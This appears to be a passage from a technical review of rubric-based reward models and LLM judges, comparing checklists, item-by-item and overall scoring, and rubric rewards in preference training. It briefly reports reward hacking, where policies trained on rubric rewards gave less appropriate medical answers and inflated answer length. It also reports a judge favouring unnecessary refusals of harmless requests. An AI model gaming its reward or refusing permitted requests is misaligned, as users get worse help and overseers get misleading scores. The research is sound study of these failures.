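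A rubric can also hide a bias in the preference labels. If labellers tend to choose longer answers, the criterion "provides sufficient detail" will reproduce many of their choices, pass the consistency filter and earn the rubric writer a reward. Nobody reading the criterion would see that it stands for length. *OpenRubrics* acknowledges that its rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying data and models.

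Reproducing the label is weak evidence that a rubric gives the real reason for a preference, because many different rubrics can do it. C2's training data shows how easily a rubric can support either answer. Kawabata and Sugawara had models write rubrics for their own use, with 16 attempts for each of 5,000 pairs. They looked for a helpful rubric, which makes the model favour the labelled answer, and a misleading one, which makes it favour the other. They found both for 4,648 pairs (93%) with Qwen3-8B and 4,903 (98%) with Tulu3-8B. These figures come from untrained judges and the most extreme rubrics. A typical rubric barely changed a trained judge's confidence.

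Kawabata and Sugawara also measured the effect of bad rubrics. They took 300 hard pairs from RM-Bench, had the base model write five rubrics for each, and used GPT-5 to rate the rubrics from 1 to 5. Every pair had at least one rubric rated 4 or 5 and one rated 1 or 2. The table shows how often judges trained on preferences without rubrics picked the labelled answer.

| Rubric given to the judge | Qwen3-8B | Tulu3-8B |
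|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 50.3 |
| Random | 62.4 | 48.3 |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 74.7 | 58.5 |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 49.3 | 39.6 |

The judges followed bad rubrics even on pairs they would otherwise have judged correctly. But GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so part of the gain from highly rated rubrics comes from how GPT-5 chose them. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate good criteria from criteria that happen to favour the labelled answer.

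In a further test with the same 300 pairs, the share of badly rated rubrics was raised from 10% to 90%. The ordinary Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. C2's judge wasn't given the label, so it must have recognised many of the bad rubrics from their content and the answers. Training on preference labels can therefore teach a judge something about the quality of a rubric. The weaker Tulu3-8B sometimes rejected useful rubrics as well, and did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when most rubrics were good.

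The risk of rationalisation is greater when the rubric writer sees the answers, as it does in CDRRM. It can pick one answer first and then write criteria that the other fails. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user wants an executive summary of a company's website. The worse answer uses headings and bullet points and breaks off mid-sentence. CDRRM's rubric requires a complete summary, which is reasonable, and forbids headings and bullet points that the user didn't ask for, which is much more debatable. Both rules favour the answer labelled as better. A writer that sees only the prompt can't tailor its criteria to one answer, although it can still learn general biases from the labels.

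The judge can rationalise too. In an example from *OpenRubrics*, a user asks whether capturing carbon dioxide from the air is a significant financial venture. Rubric-RM picks the answer labelled as better, on the grounds that the other one doesn't state a position. But the other answer concludes that the technology could become financially viable, which is arguably a position. Training would still reward the choice because it matches the label. Rubric-ARROW reduces the problem by scoring each answer alone, so its judge can't pick a winner and then adjust the verdicts to fit.

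In another experiment, Liu and colleagues removed one to three criteria per example from a training set in which most rubrics had at least seven, then retrained the judge. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant, but accuracy would also change little if the judge mostly decided from the answers themselves and used the rubric to justify its choice.

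Two tests could distinguish these explanations. If a judge really uses the rubric, reversing a decisive criterion while keeping the answers fixed should change its choice. To test whether rubrics hide biases in the labels, researchers could add a known bias to the labels, for instance by always labelling the longer of two equally good answers as better, and then check whether the trained rubric writer produces criteria that favour length and whether a person reading those criteria would notice the bias.

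## Does judging item by item agree better with people?

People often disagree about which answer is better, so no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose the woman with diabetes gets two answers, and 60% of people prefer A while 40% prefer B. Two people picked at random then agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 60% of the time, which is the highest rate possible for that pair. A judge's agreement with people therefore means little unless we also know how often people agree with each other on the same material.

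### How much people agree with one another

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and agreed with a kappa of 0.268. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the answers in each of 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, and the preferences implied by their ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.389. On 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators picked different winners and at least one had a clear preference.

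People agree with each other far more when there is a clear right answer. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) uses two datasets that show the difference. On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair clearly follows the instruction better, annotators agree more than 90% of the time. On InFoBench, three language-processing specialists rated answers from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at only 0.353 on the easier prompts and 0.519 on the harder ones.

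Raters can disagree even on a narrow question. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports how well two to four trained raters agreed on German students' answers to four economics problems. The paper uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and works with any number of raters.

| Problem | Criterion with least agreement | Criterion with most agreement | Average of all criteria |
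|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging people to save energy | 0.04 (clear conclusion) | 0.65 (refers to the problem) | 0.65 |
| Pilots' strike | 0.25 (refers to the problem) | 0.64 (coherence) | 0.67 |
| Location for a start-up | 0.20 (task-specific arguments) | 0.58 (number of arguments) | 0.58 |
| Wind park | 0.23 (refers to the problem) | 0.63 (task-specific arguments) | 0.71 |

On all four problems, the raters agreed on the average at least as well as on the single criterion they agreed on most. When a program adds up the item scores, errors on separate items partly cancel, whether people or language models did the scoring. But the average was calculated from the criterion scores, so we can't tell from these figures whether the raters would have agreed more or less if they had given each answer one overall mark.

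The table leaves out the criterion of whether the student made a serious attempt, which doesn't count towards the average. Alpha for that criterion ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. The lowest value comes from the pilots' strike, where the raters were unanimous on 93% of answers. Nearly every student passed, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement.

In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people rated comments on eight items, and alpha ranged from 0.54 for "status" to 0.81 for "respect". The Sparrow raters are more direct evidence that narrower questions can help, because they judged both specific rules and harm in general and agreed more about the rules.

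### Error and difference of taste

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates two sources of disagreement. Lapses of attention and unclear guidelines produce noise, which better instructions can reduce. Other disagreements come from people's beliefs and experience, and averaging them away loses information. Similarly, *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that a model can learn systematic differences between annotators but not random variation.

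Some of the disagreement arises because annotators are inconsistent. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators saw five questions twice and gave the same answer 82% of the time. But error explains only a small part of the split preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of those pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, format in 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in an answer, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

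Reward models trained on overall preference labels scored one answer well above the other even when annotators disagreed about which was better, much as they did when annotators agreed. This happened even when the training data included every annotator's label. Verdicts on separate criteria could keep more information about the disagreement, by showing when annotators agree on what each answer does and differ only over how much each criterion should count.

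### How noisy a judge's overall score is

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured the noise in overall scores from 12 judges. For each of 5,000 prompts, every judge rated a preferred and a rejected answer, scoring each answer ten times on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The judges saw one answer at a time, without a reference answer, and ran at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the output vary.

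When the most stable judges rated the same answer repeatedly, 70% to 80% of their ratings matched the most common one, compared with 40% to 50% for the least stable judges. A developer can remove most of this variation by always taking the judge's most probable rating.

The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On the ten-point scale, some of the largest judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Many pairs therefore tied. On the five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, rated the two equally in 42.5%, and rated the rejected answer higher in 7.4%. On the ten-point scale, the figures were 61.2%, 27.1% and 11.7%. The finer scale broke many ties, but more than a quarter of them in favor of the rejected answer. The preferences in this test came from GPT-4, not from people.

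Part of the problem is that the judge has to give a whole number. Girrbach and colleagues also averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each, as RaRE does. This raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points compared with ordinary ten-point ratings, even though ties in the ordinary ratings counted as coin flips. A long checklist can therefore beat a five-point rating partly because its scale is finer.

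### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

An item-by-item judge can either list the claims in the answer and check each one, as many systems for detecting factual errors do, or start from a list of what the answer should contain, as most rubrics do. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared both methods with an overall judgement, keeping the judge, the inputs and the level of detail in the instructions the same.

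The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. In one call, it decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partially supported. In one version, the judge split the candidate into claims and checked them against the reference. In another, it split the reference into claims and checked whether the candidate covered them. In a third, it did both. For the overall judgement, it considered correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims.

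Zhang used 200 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose answers should cover several readings, QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of labels each judge got right.

| Dataset and judge | Answer split | Overall judgement | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
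| **ASQA** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| **QAMPARI** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
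| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

On ASQA, splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the overall judgement. This range includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang tested only on those two versions. Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the overall judgement and used 28% to 29% more tokens. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer was at least as good as the overall judgement for every judge, and significantly better for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

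A likely reason is that a list of an answer's claims can't show what the answer leaves out. Suppose the reference for the woman with diabetes names shakiness, sweating and confusion as warning signs and advises taking sugar, but an answer mentions only shakiness. Splitting the answer gives one claim, which the reference supports, so the answer passes its only check. Splitting the reference gives four claims, of which the answer covers one. A false statement, by contrast, is in the list of the answer's claims, so the judge can check it against the reference.

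The results on incomplete ASQA answers fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of them as incomplete when the answer was split, 46.5% when it judged the answer overall, and 87% when the reference was split. Telling the judge to consider completeness didn't help in a test on 50 ASQA items. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% with the answer split, with or without that instruction, and 88% to 94% with three wordings of the overall judgement. Zhang still presents the mechanism as a hypothesis, because the versions differ in other ways besides the list.

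Zhang constructed these labels rather than collecting human judgements. The fully supported answers were exact copies of the reference, and for ASQA and QAMPARI the partially supported ones contained half of the listed answers. A judge that goes through the reference claim by claim performs almost exactly the check that defines the label.

Zhang also labelled 60 items by hand and disagreed with nine of the constructed labels, all on ASQA. For example, Zhang counted as supported an incomplete answer that gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. By the hand labels, splitting the answer was right on 54 or 55 of the 60 items, the overall judgement on 52 or 53, and splitting the reference on 50 to 52. This order is the reverse of that on ASQA's constructed labels. The differences are tiny and the labels come from one person, but the results show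 that the best method depends on whether an omission counts as a fault.

A stricter reading of the reference can also reject good answers. When Claude models wrote new answers to 50 ASQA questions, judges that split the reference into items accepted only 16% to 38% of the complete responses. Nobody had checked whether those responses covered everything in the reference, so some of the rejections may have been right. A rubric built from one expert's answer carries the same risk of rejecting good answers.

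### Checklists compared with ratings

Early studies of checklists were mostly positive. In TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes two to eight yes/no questions for each prompt. Furuhashi and colleagues report that TICK found these checklists improve a judge's correlation with human evaluation. *Check-Eval* (Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo, 2024) also correlated better with human judgements than two earlier methods, G-Eval and GPTScore.

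The similarly named but separate *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed results. It starts with qualities that people had already rated, such as the fluency or relevance of a summary. People divide each quality into parts and write a yes/no question for each part, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then adds more questions and removes those that overlap or don't fit. The judge answers about 25 questions per quality, and the score is the share of yes answers.

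In G-Eval, the judge rates each quality on a numerical scale. Using a checklist instead raised the rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over 12 judges, from 0.40 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.48 to 0.56 on dialogue. Most of the gain on summaries came from judges whose G-Eval ratings agreed poorly with human ratings. Mistral-Small rose from 0.18 to 0.45 and GPT-4o from 0.32 to 0.50, while GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. On dialogue, the checklist lowered Mistral-Small's correlation from 0.58 to 0.47.

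Agreement among the 12 judges also rose, with alpha going from 0.09 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 on dialogue. The result therefore depends less on which judge a developer picks, although judges can agree and still be wrong. The comparison doesn't test a rubric against a single overall score, since G-Eval already rates each quality separately. G-Eval's ratings were also whole numbers, so the finer scale of a 25-item checklist may account for some of the improvement.

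Lee, Kim and colleagues also had three people fill in the checklists. Their kappa on the relevance of 100 summaries was 0.53, so they still disagreed considerably when answering yes/no questions. On another 20 summaries, the people's checklist totals had a correlation of 0.69 with the original human ratings and 0.72 to 0.73 with the checklist totals of three large judges. Switching from a rating to a checklist therefore reduced agreement about as much as switching from people to language models. If the two losses are independent, multiplying the correlations predicts a correlation of about 0.50 between the judges' checklist totals and the human ratings, close to the observed 0.46 to 0.55. This estimate is rough because it uses only 20 summaries, but it suggests that better verdicts alone would not make the judges' totals match the human ratings, because the checklist and the ratings measure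 somewhat different things.

### A mixed result for checklists

Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether a checklist helps when the judge still makes the final decision. The judge first marked each item yes, no or "not applicable", then picked the better of two responses or rated a response from 1 to 5. They used eight judges and had GPT-4o write the checklists in six ways, one of which used TICK's instructions. They also tried using a checklist only where the judge had given inconsistent results without one.

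On 885 pairs from LLMBar, where people mostly agree, checklists helped a little. Six of the eight judges were least accurate without a checklist. Using checklists selectively led to a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method.

On 250 InFoBench answers rated from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively did not significantly improve agreement with people in any of the 48 combinations. For each judge, both the highest and the lowest agreement came from using some kind of checklist, and no method of writing checklists was consistently best. Picking the best of the six methods after seeing the results would overstate the benefit.

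They then removed checklist items one at a time to find which ones moved Qwen2.5-7B's scores away from the human scores. In the checklists that had made agreement worse, about 40% of the items had this effect. Yet when the researchers read 102 of these harmful items, they judged more than 85% to be usable, and 77% of those matched criteria that people had written for the same kind of task.

Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings are inconsistent, which is plausible given how poorly the InFoBench raters agreed. Or the raters may have cared about these items but given them little weight. A person may agree that a letter should have 250 words and still give a good letter of 300 words top marks. In that case the checklist identifies a real fault but gives it too much weight, and a comparison with overall ratings can't distinguish this from a bad criterion.

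### Votes on criteria compared with an overall choice

*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) replaces the judge's overall choice with votes on separate questions. The judge first compares 1,985 pairs from RewardBench without criteria. It then uses the pairs it got wrong to write conditional questions, such as which answer better meets some requirement if the user asks for code. The system sorts the questions into 25 groups. For each new pair, the judge selects the relevant groups and votes A, B or "not applicable" on each question, and the majority wins.

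The table gives accuracy on 1,000 other pairs, leaving out those on which the votes tied.

| Judge | Overall choice | Votes on criteria | Pairs with tied votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |

The votes were less accurate for all three judges, although the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash wasn't statistically significant. This comparison leaves out pairs where the votes tied, which favours the votes because the overall choice got 67% to 70% of those pairs right. If a tie counts as half right, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 91.8% with votes and 93.6% with its overall choice, and the gap for Qwen2-VL-7B grows from 3.5 points to 6.3. The voting method had also learned from labelled pairs that the overall choice didn't use.

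The average hides large differences between tasks. On requests that a model should refuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 91.5% because the questions directly addressed refusal. On harmless requests that only look dangerous, accuracy was about 27% lower than with the overall choice, because the judge selected safety questions that didn't apply and that favoured an unnecessary refusal. Results were also worse on code and reasoning, where separate votes can't replace running a program or following a derivation to the end.

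With ten questions per group, SESSE takes about 282 calls per pair, although Gemini 2.5 Flash reached its best accuracy with only two. For a strong judge, the extra calls provide a record of why an answer won but don't improve agreement with the labels.

### Using criteria and an overall score together

Scoring by criteria and scoring overall can produce different errors, so combining them may work better than either alone. He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, using a system called DualJudge. The judge gives each answer an overall score. It also compares the criteria two at a time, rating from 1 to 9 how much more important one is than the other, and a program turns these ratings into weights for a criteria-based score.

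The program checks whether the stated importances fit together. If accuracy is twice as important as clarity, and clarity three times as important as format, accuracy should be six times as important as format. A consistency ratio, CR, measures how far the judge departs from this, with 0 for a perfect fit. The final score is

final score = α × criteria score + (1 − α) × overall score, with α = e^(−7 × CR)

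With a CR of 0.05, the criteria count for 70% of the final score. With a CR of 0, the overall score doesn't count. This is hard to justify, because a judge can rank its criteria consistently and still misjudge the answers.

The table shows accuracy on 620 pairs from JudgeBench, for scores given on two scales.

| Judge | Overall, 1–10 | Combined, 1–10 | Overall, 1–5 | Combined, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
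| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.8 | 77.0 | 71.8 | 78.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.8 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 87.0 |

A combined score was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings. The exception was Qwen3.5-35B on the ten-point scale, where the overall score alone did best. For the two GPT-OSS judges, criteria alone were more accurate than the overall score but less accurate than the combined score. For Qwen3.5-9B on the ten-point scale, criteria alone were 81.4% accurate, slightly below the overall score. Replacing each statement of importance with a range that narrows as the judge's confidence grows raised this to 83.6%.

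JudgeBench's labels record which answer is correct, so these gains don't show closer agreement with people's preferences. Some of the improvement may also come from using a second score of any kind, which would break ties and average out noise. Averaging two overall scores from the same judge would be a fairer baseline for the combination than a single score.

### Which tasks benefit

Judging item by item has the clearest advantage when an answer must contain specific things and someone knows what they are. Splitting the reference did best on ASQA for this reason, and human-written rubrics helped every judge on RubricBench. The advantage depends on the list being right. For medical advice, a doctor's list of necessary warnings should help a judge notice an omission, but a list of the claims in the answer would not.

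When the main danger is a false statement, checking the answer's claims one by one is at least as good as judging the answer overall. A medical rubric needs to check for both false statements and omissions, but doing both in one call may weaken the check for omissions. On ASQA, judges that split both the answer and the reference into claims did worse than judges that split only the reference. Separate calls might avoid this, but Zhang tested only single calls.

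There is little evidence that criteria make a strong judge more accurate on general comparisons. Weaker judges often gain more, as CheckEval and DualJudge show, but SESSE shows that they can also become less accurate when they have to write the questions and decide which ones apply. The quality of the criteria and how the system uses them seem to matter as much as the judge's strength.

When people disagree about length, tone or format, criteria can be used to record the difference but not to determine who is right. Weights learned from preference labels, as in Support Vector Rubrics, at least reflect what the labellers chose as a group. Combining criteria with an overall judgement also makes most sense here, because the overall judgement can reflect qualities that nobody listed. The closest evidence from human labels is the gain from combining ratings and preferences on HelpSteer2, though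 this did not involve rubric verdicts. DualJudge's combination has not yet been tested against several people's preferences on questions of taste.

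## What models trained on rubric rewards gain over models trained on overall scores

Written criteria don't reliably make a strong judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but that doesn't settle whether they help train a better policy, which is the purpose of a reward. The direct test is to train the same policy twice with the same judge, once with written criteria and once without. Two studies from July 2025 did this, one with DPO and one with GRPO.

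### Checklists turned into preference pairs

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF) in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answered each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B then read these answers, wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers also gave every checklist one fixed item, with a weight of 100, that requires a direct answer in a fitting tone without irrelevant material. They added it because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

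The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. The 72B judge model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and its scores were averaged over 25 runs to reduce noise. If a program could check an item exactly, such as a required keyword, the judge's score was averaged with the program's result of 0 or 100. The reward for each answer was the weighted average of its item scores.

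Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of answer pairs whose scores differed most on at least one rubric item, marked the answer with the higher reward as preferred, and trained the policy with DPO. The policy never receives the item scores, so any gain must come from better preference labels or a better choice of pairs.

The researchers repeated the procedure with other ways of choosing the preferred answer. In the closest comparison, the same 72B judge used almost the same prompt but no checklist, and gave each answer 25 overall scores. In another, it rated four general qualities, such as truthfulness, from 1 to 5. The last two comparisons used the reward models ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward.

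| Source of the preference label | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| 72B judge, overall score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge, four general qualities | 80.0 | 72.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| 72B judge and programs, checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

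The InFoBench column gives the share of requirements that the answers meet. The FollowBench column gives the hard satisfaction rate, which is the share of answers that meet every constraint in the instruction. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare whole answers with those of another model, and the table gives win rates adjusted for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval.

With the same judge, training on checklists instead of overall scores raised the InFoBench result by 8.0 points and the FollowBench result by 5.0. Both benchmarks check answers one requirement at a time, much as the checklists do, so they may favour RLCF. But the checklist-trained model also led by about four points on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which don't score requirements separately.

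Not all of this lead comes from the criteria. Without the programs, RLCF scored 73.8 on FollowBench, which reduces its lead there to 3.5 points. The judge also gave 25 scores for each checklist item, but only 25 for the whole answer when it had no checklist. The overall score was also a poor reward, since training on it made the policy worse on three of the four benchmarks. For example, when a user wanted "Hello how are you doing?" translated into Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

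Rating four general qualities made the same judge much more useful. RLCF's lead over that policy was 4.1 points on InFoBench, 2.7 on FollowBench and 0.5 on Arena-Hard, and it was 1.6 points behind on AlpacaEval. (The FollowBench lead is uncertain, because the scores by difficulty level behind the 72.6 average only 70.1.)

The policy trained with Skywork-Reward, a reward model that learned from preference labels, scored highest on both tests of general preference. It beat RLCF on AlpacaEval by 4.4 points with length adjustment and 8.6 points without it. The same policy got worse on FollowBench and on IFEval's two strict measures, but improved slightly on the two looser ones. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for instructions with explicit requirements, but not for general chat.

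Training the policy to imitate the 72B model's own answers lowered its InFoBench score to 73.5, so RLCF's gain isn't simply knowledge copied from a larger model. Training on checklists written from the instruction alone, without the sample answers RLCF normally uses, worked as well on InFoBench (84.3) but worse on FollowBench (72.8).

### Scores with and without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues used the rubric directly as a reward for GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, in each case with a reference answer to work from. GPT-4o mini, the judge, supplied one of five rewards:

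- an overall score from 1 to 10
- an overall score from 1 to 10, with the reference answer for comparison
- the share of four generic criteria met, with the same four for every prompt
- the weighted share met of the criteria written for that prompt
- a single score from 1 to 10, given after reading the criteria written for that prompt

The last reward produced the best policies overall. It beat the plain overall score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, in relative terms. For a policy that answers 35% of the GPQA questions correctly, a 7% gain would be about 2.5 percentage points. The advantage over scores given with a reference answer was small on both benchmarks. Generic criteria did worse than prompt-specific ones, so splitting the judgement into verdicts doesn't help much if the criteria aren't specific to the question.

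A further experiment lets us separate the value of the rubric from the value of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| | Score without a rubric | Score with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9 | 32.0 |
| Reference answer available | 31.7 | 35.9 |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. When there was a reference but no rubric, the judge read the reference; when there was also a rubric, only the rubric writer read it. Much of the full 12-point gap therefore comes from the expert information in the reference, which a judge can also use without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" scoring with a reference, but the rubric method scored only 32.0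 against 31.7.

The policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8, slightly below the 35.9 for rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. This is surprising because the test uses physicians' rubrics and because human rubrics were so much better on RubricBench, although the models there had to write criteria without a reference answer. Even weak models wrote rubrics that were useful in training. The policy scored 31.9 with rubrics that a 7B Qwen model wrote without references, and 34.2 with GPT-4o's rubrics.

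Differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Apparently the same set-up, with o3-mini rubrics based on references, scored 35.9 in one comparison and 37.2 in another. In the second comparison, removing the criteria's importance labels raised the score to 38.8, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9.

Gunjal and colleagues also varied the judge used in training.

| Judge | Overall score | Score with a rubric | Gain |
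|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 22.0 | 26.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9 | 25.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4 | 26.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.3 | 27.9 | 2.6 |

The paper concludes that rubrics help small judges and make results depend less on the judge. The smallest judge gained most, but the next smallest gained almost nothing, and the range of scores across judges narrowed only from 3.4 points to 2.9. A separate test of accuracy supports this conclusion better. Judges of different sizes scored about 3,000 physician-approved answers and versions that o3 had deliberately made worse. The rubric helped every judge tell the two apart, and it helped the smaller judges most.

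GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the HealthBench gain could reflect that judge's biases. The policies trained without rubrics had the same advantage, though. The gain was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, which mostly avoids the problem because it has an answer key.

### One score or separate verdicts

The best reward in *Rubrics as Rewards* was an overall score, which suggests that the gain comes more from having written criteria than from judging each one separately. Two studies from 2026 tested this with newer models.

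*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts three times under each aggregation rule, using the same criteria throughout. Doubao-mini judged responses during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results. In the table, "Coverage" is the HealthBench score under each conversation's own criteria. "Appropriateness" uses physician-consensus criteria that were not used in training.

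| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The single score was better on both measures, and its advantage over the weighted sum in appropriateness also appeared with Qwen3-8B and in dialogue. Both rewards made the policy's answers less appropriate than before training, which is a form of reward hacking. In science, the single score recovered little of this loss.

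The other comparison comes from the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) by the South Korean company NAVER. It describes a medical model based on Gemma 4 31B, which is more than four times as large as Gunjal and colleagues' policy. NAVER trained two versions for 200 steps, one on separate verdicts and one on a single score. It tested both on HealthBench Hard, which contains 1,000 of the most difficult HealthBench conversations, and on HealthBench Professional, which contains 525 conversations written by physicians.

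| Test | Separate verdicts | One score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

Whether separate verdicts or a single score looks like the better reward depends entirely on the adjustment for length. Separate verdicts led the policy to meet 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9% for the single score, but its answers grew to about twice the length. The report suggests this is because adding up the verdicts rewards every further criterion met, while a judge giving one score may stop raising it once an answer is good enough. NAVER's team chose the single score for this stage of training.

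One argument for separate verdicts is that they give more information about each criterion. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) considers a judge that compares two answers on K equally weighted criteria at once. A difference on any one criterion has only 1/K of its full influence on the choice, so the choice gives only 1/K² as much information about that difference as a comparison on that criterion alone would, or 1/64 with eight criteria. This matters if a developer wants to improve one particular quality, but it matters less if the aim is a higher total, because the policy then doesn't need to learn which criterion made the difference.

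Experiments on logic problems also provide some support. *Rubric as Reward*, a different study from Gunjal and colleagues', trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and found that splitting a set of checks into explicit criteria worked better than merging them into one composite reward. The best policy solved 51.8% of 166 hard problems, 6.6 points more than the baseline, or about 11 problems. Software checked the answer, the validity of the steps and the format. Such verdicts contain few errors and are hard to improve just by adding text to an answer, so separate verdicts may be safer in logic than in medical advice.

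### Why a less accurate reward can train a better policy

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested their checklist scores on RewardBench, and the specialised reward models did better in most categories. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| RewardBench category | Checklist | ArmoRM | Skywork-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard chat | 80.7 | 76.8 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 71.4 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
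| Reasoning | 88.5 | 97.3 | 98.1 |

Yet the checklists trained the better policy on instruction following. The two results are not fully comparable, which explains part of the mismatch. The checklists tested on RewardBench were written without sample answers, unlike those that trained the best policy. RewardBench also tests safety, which none of the five policy tests measured, and Viswanathan and colleagues say RLCF is no substitute for safety training. Skywork-Reward, the most accurate of the three, trained the best policy for general chat.

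Another explanation is that accuracy counts only the order of two answers and ignores how far apart their rewards are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the reward over answers sampled from the policy. This variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers. They prove that, if it is low, policy gradient methods such as GRPO improve the policy slowly, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to

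variance^(−1/3)

so a variance eight times smaller doubles the bound.

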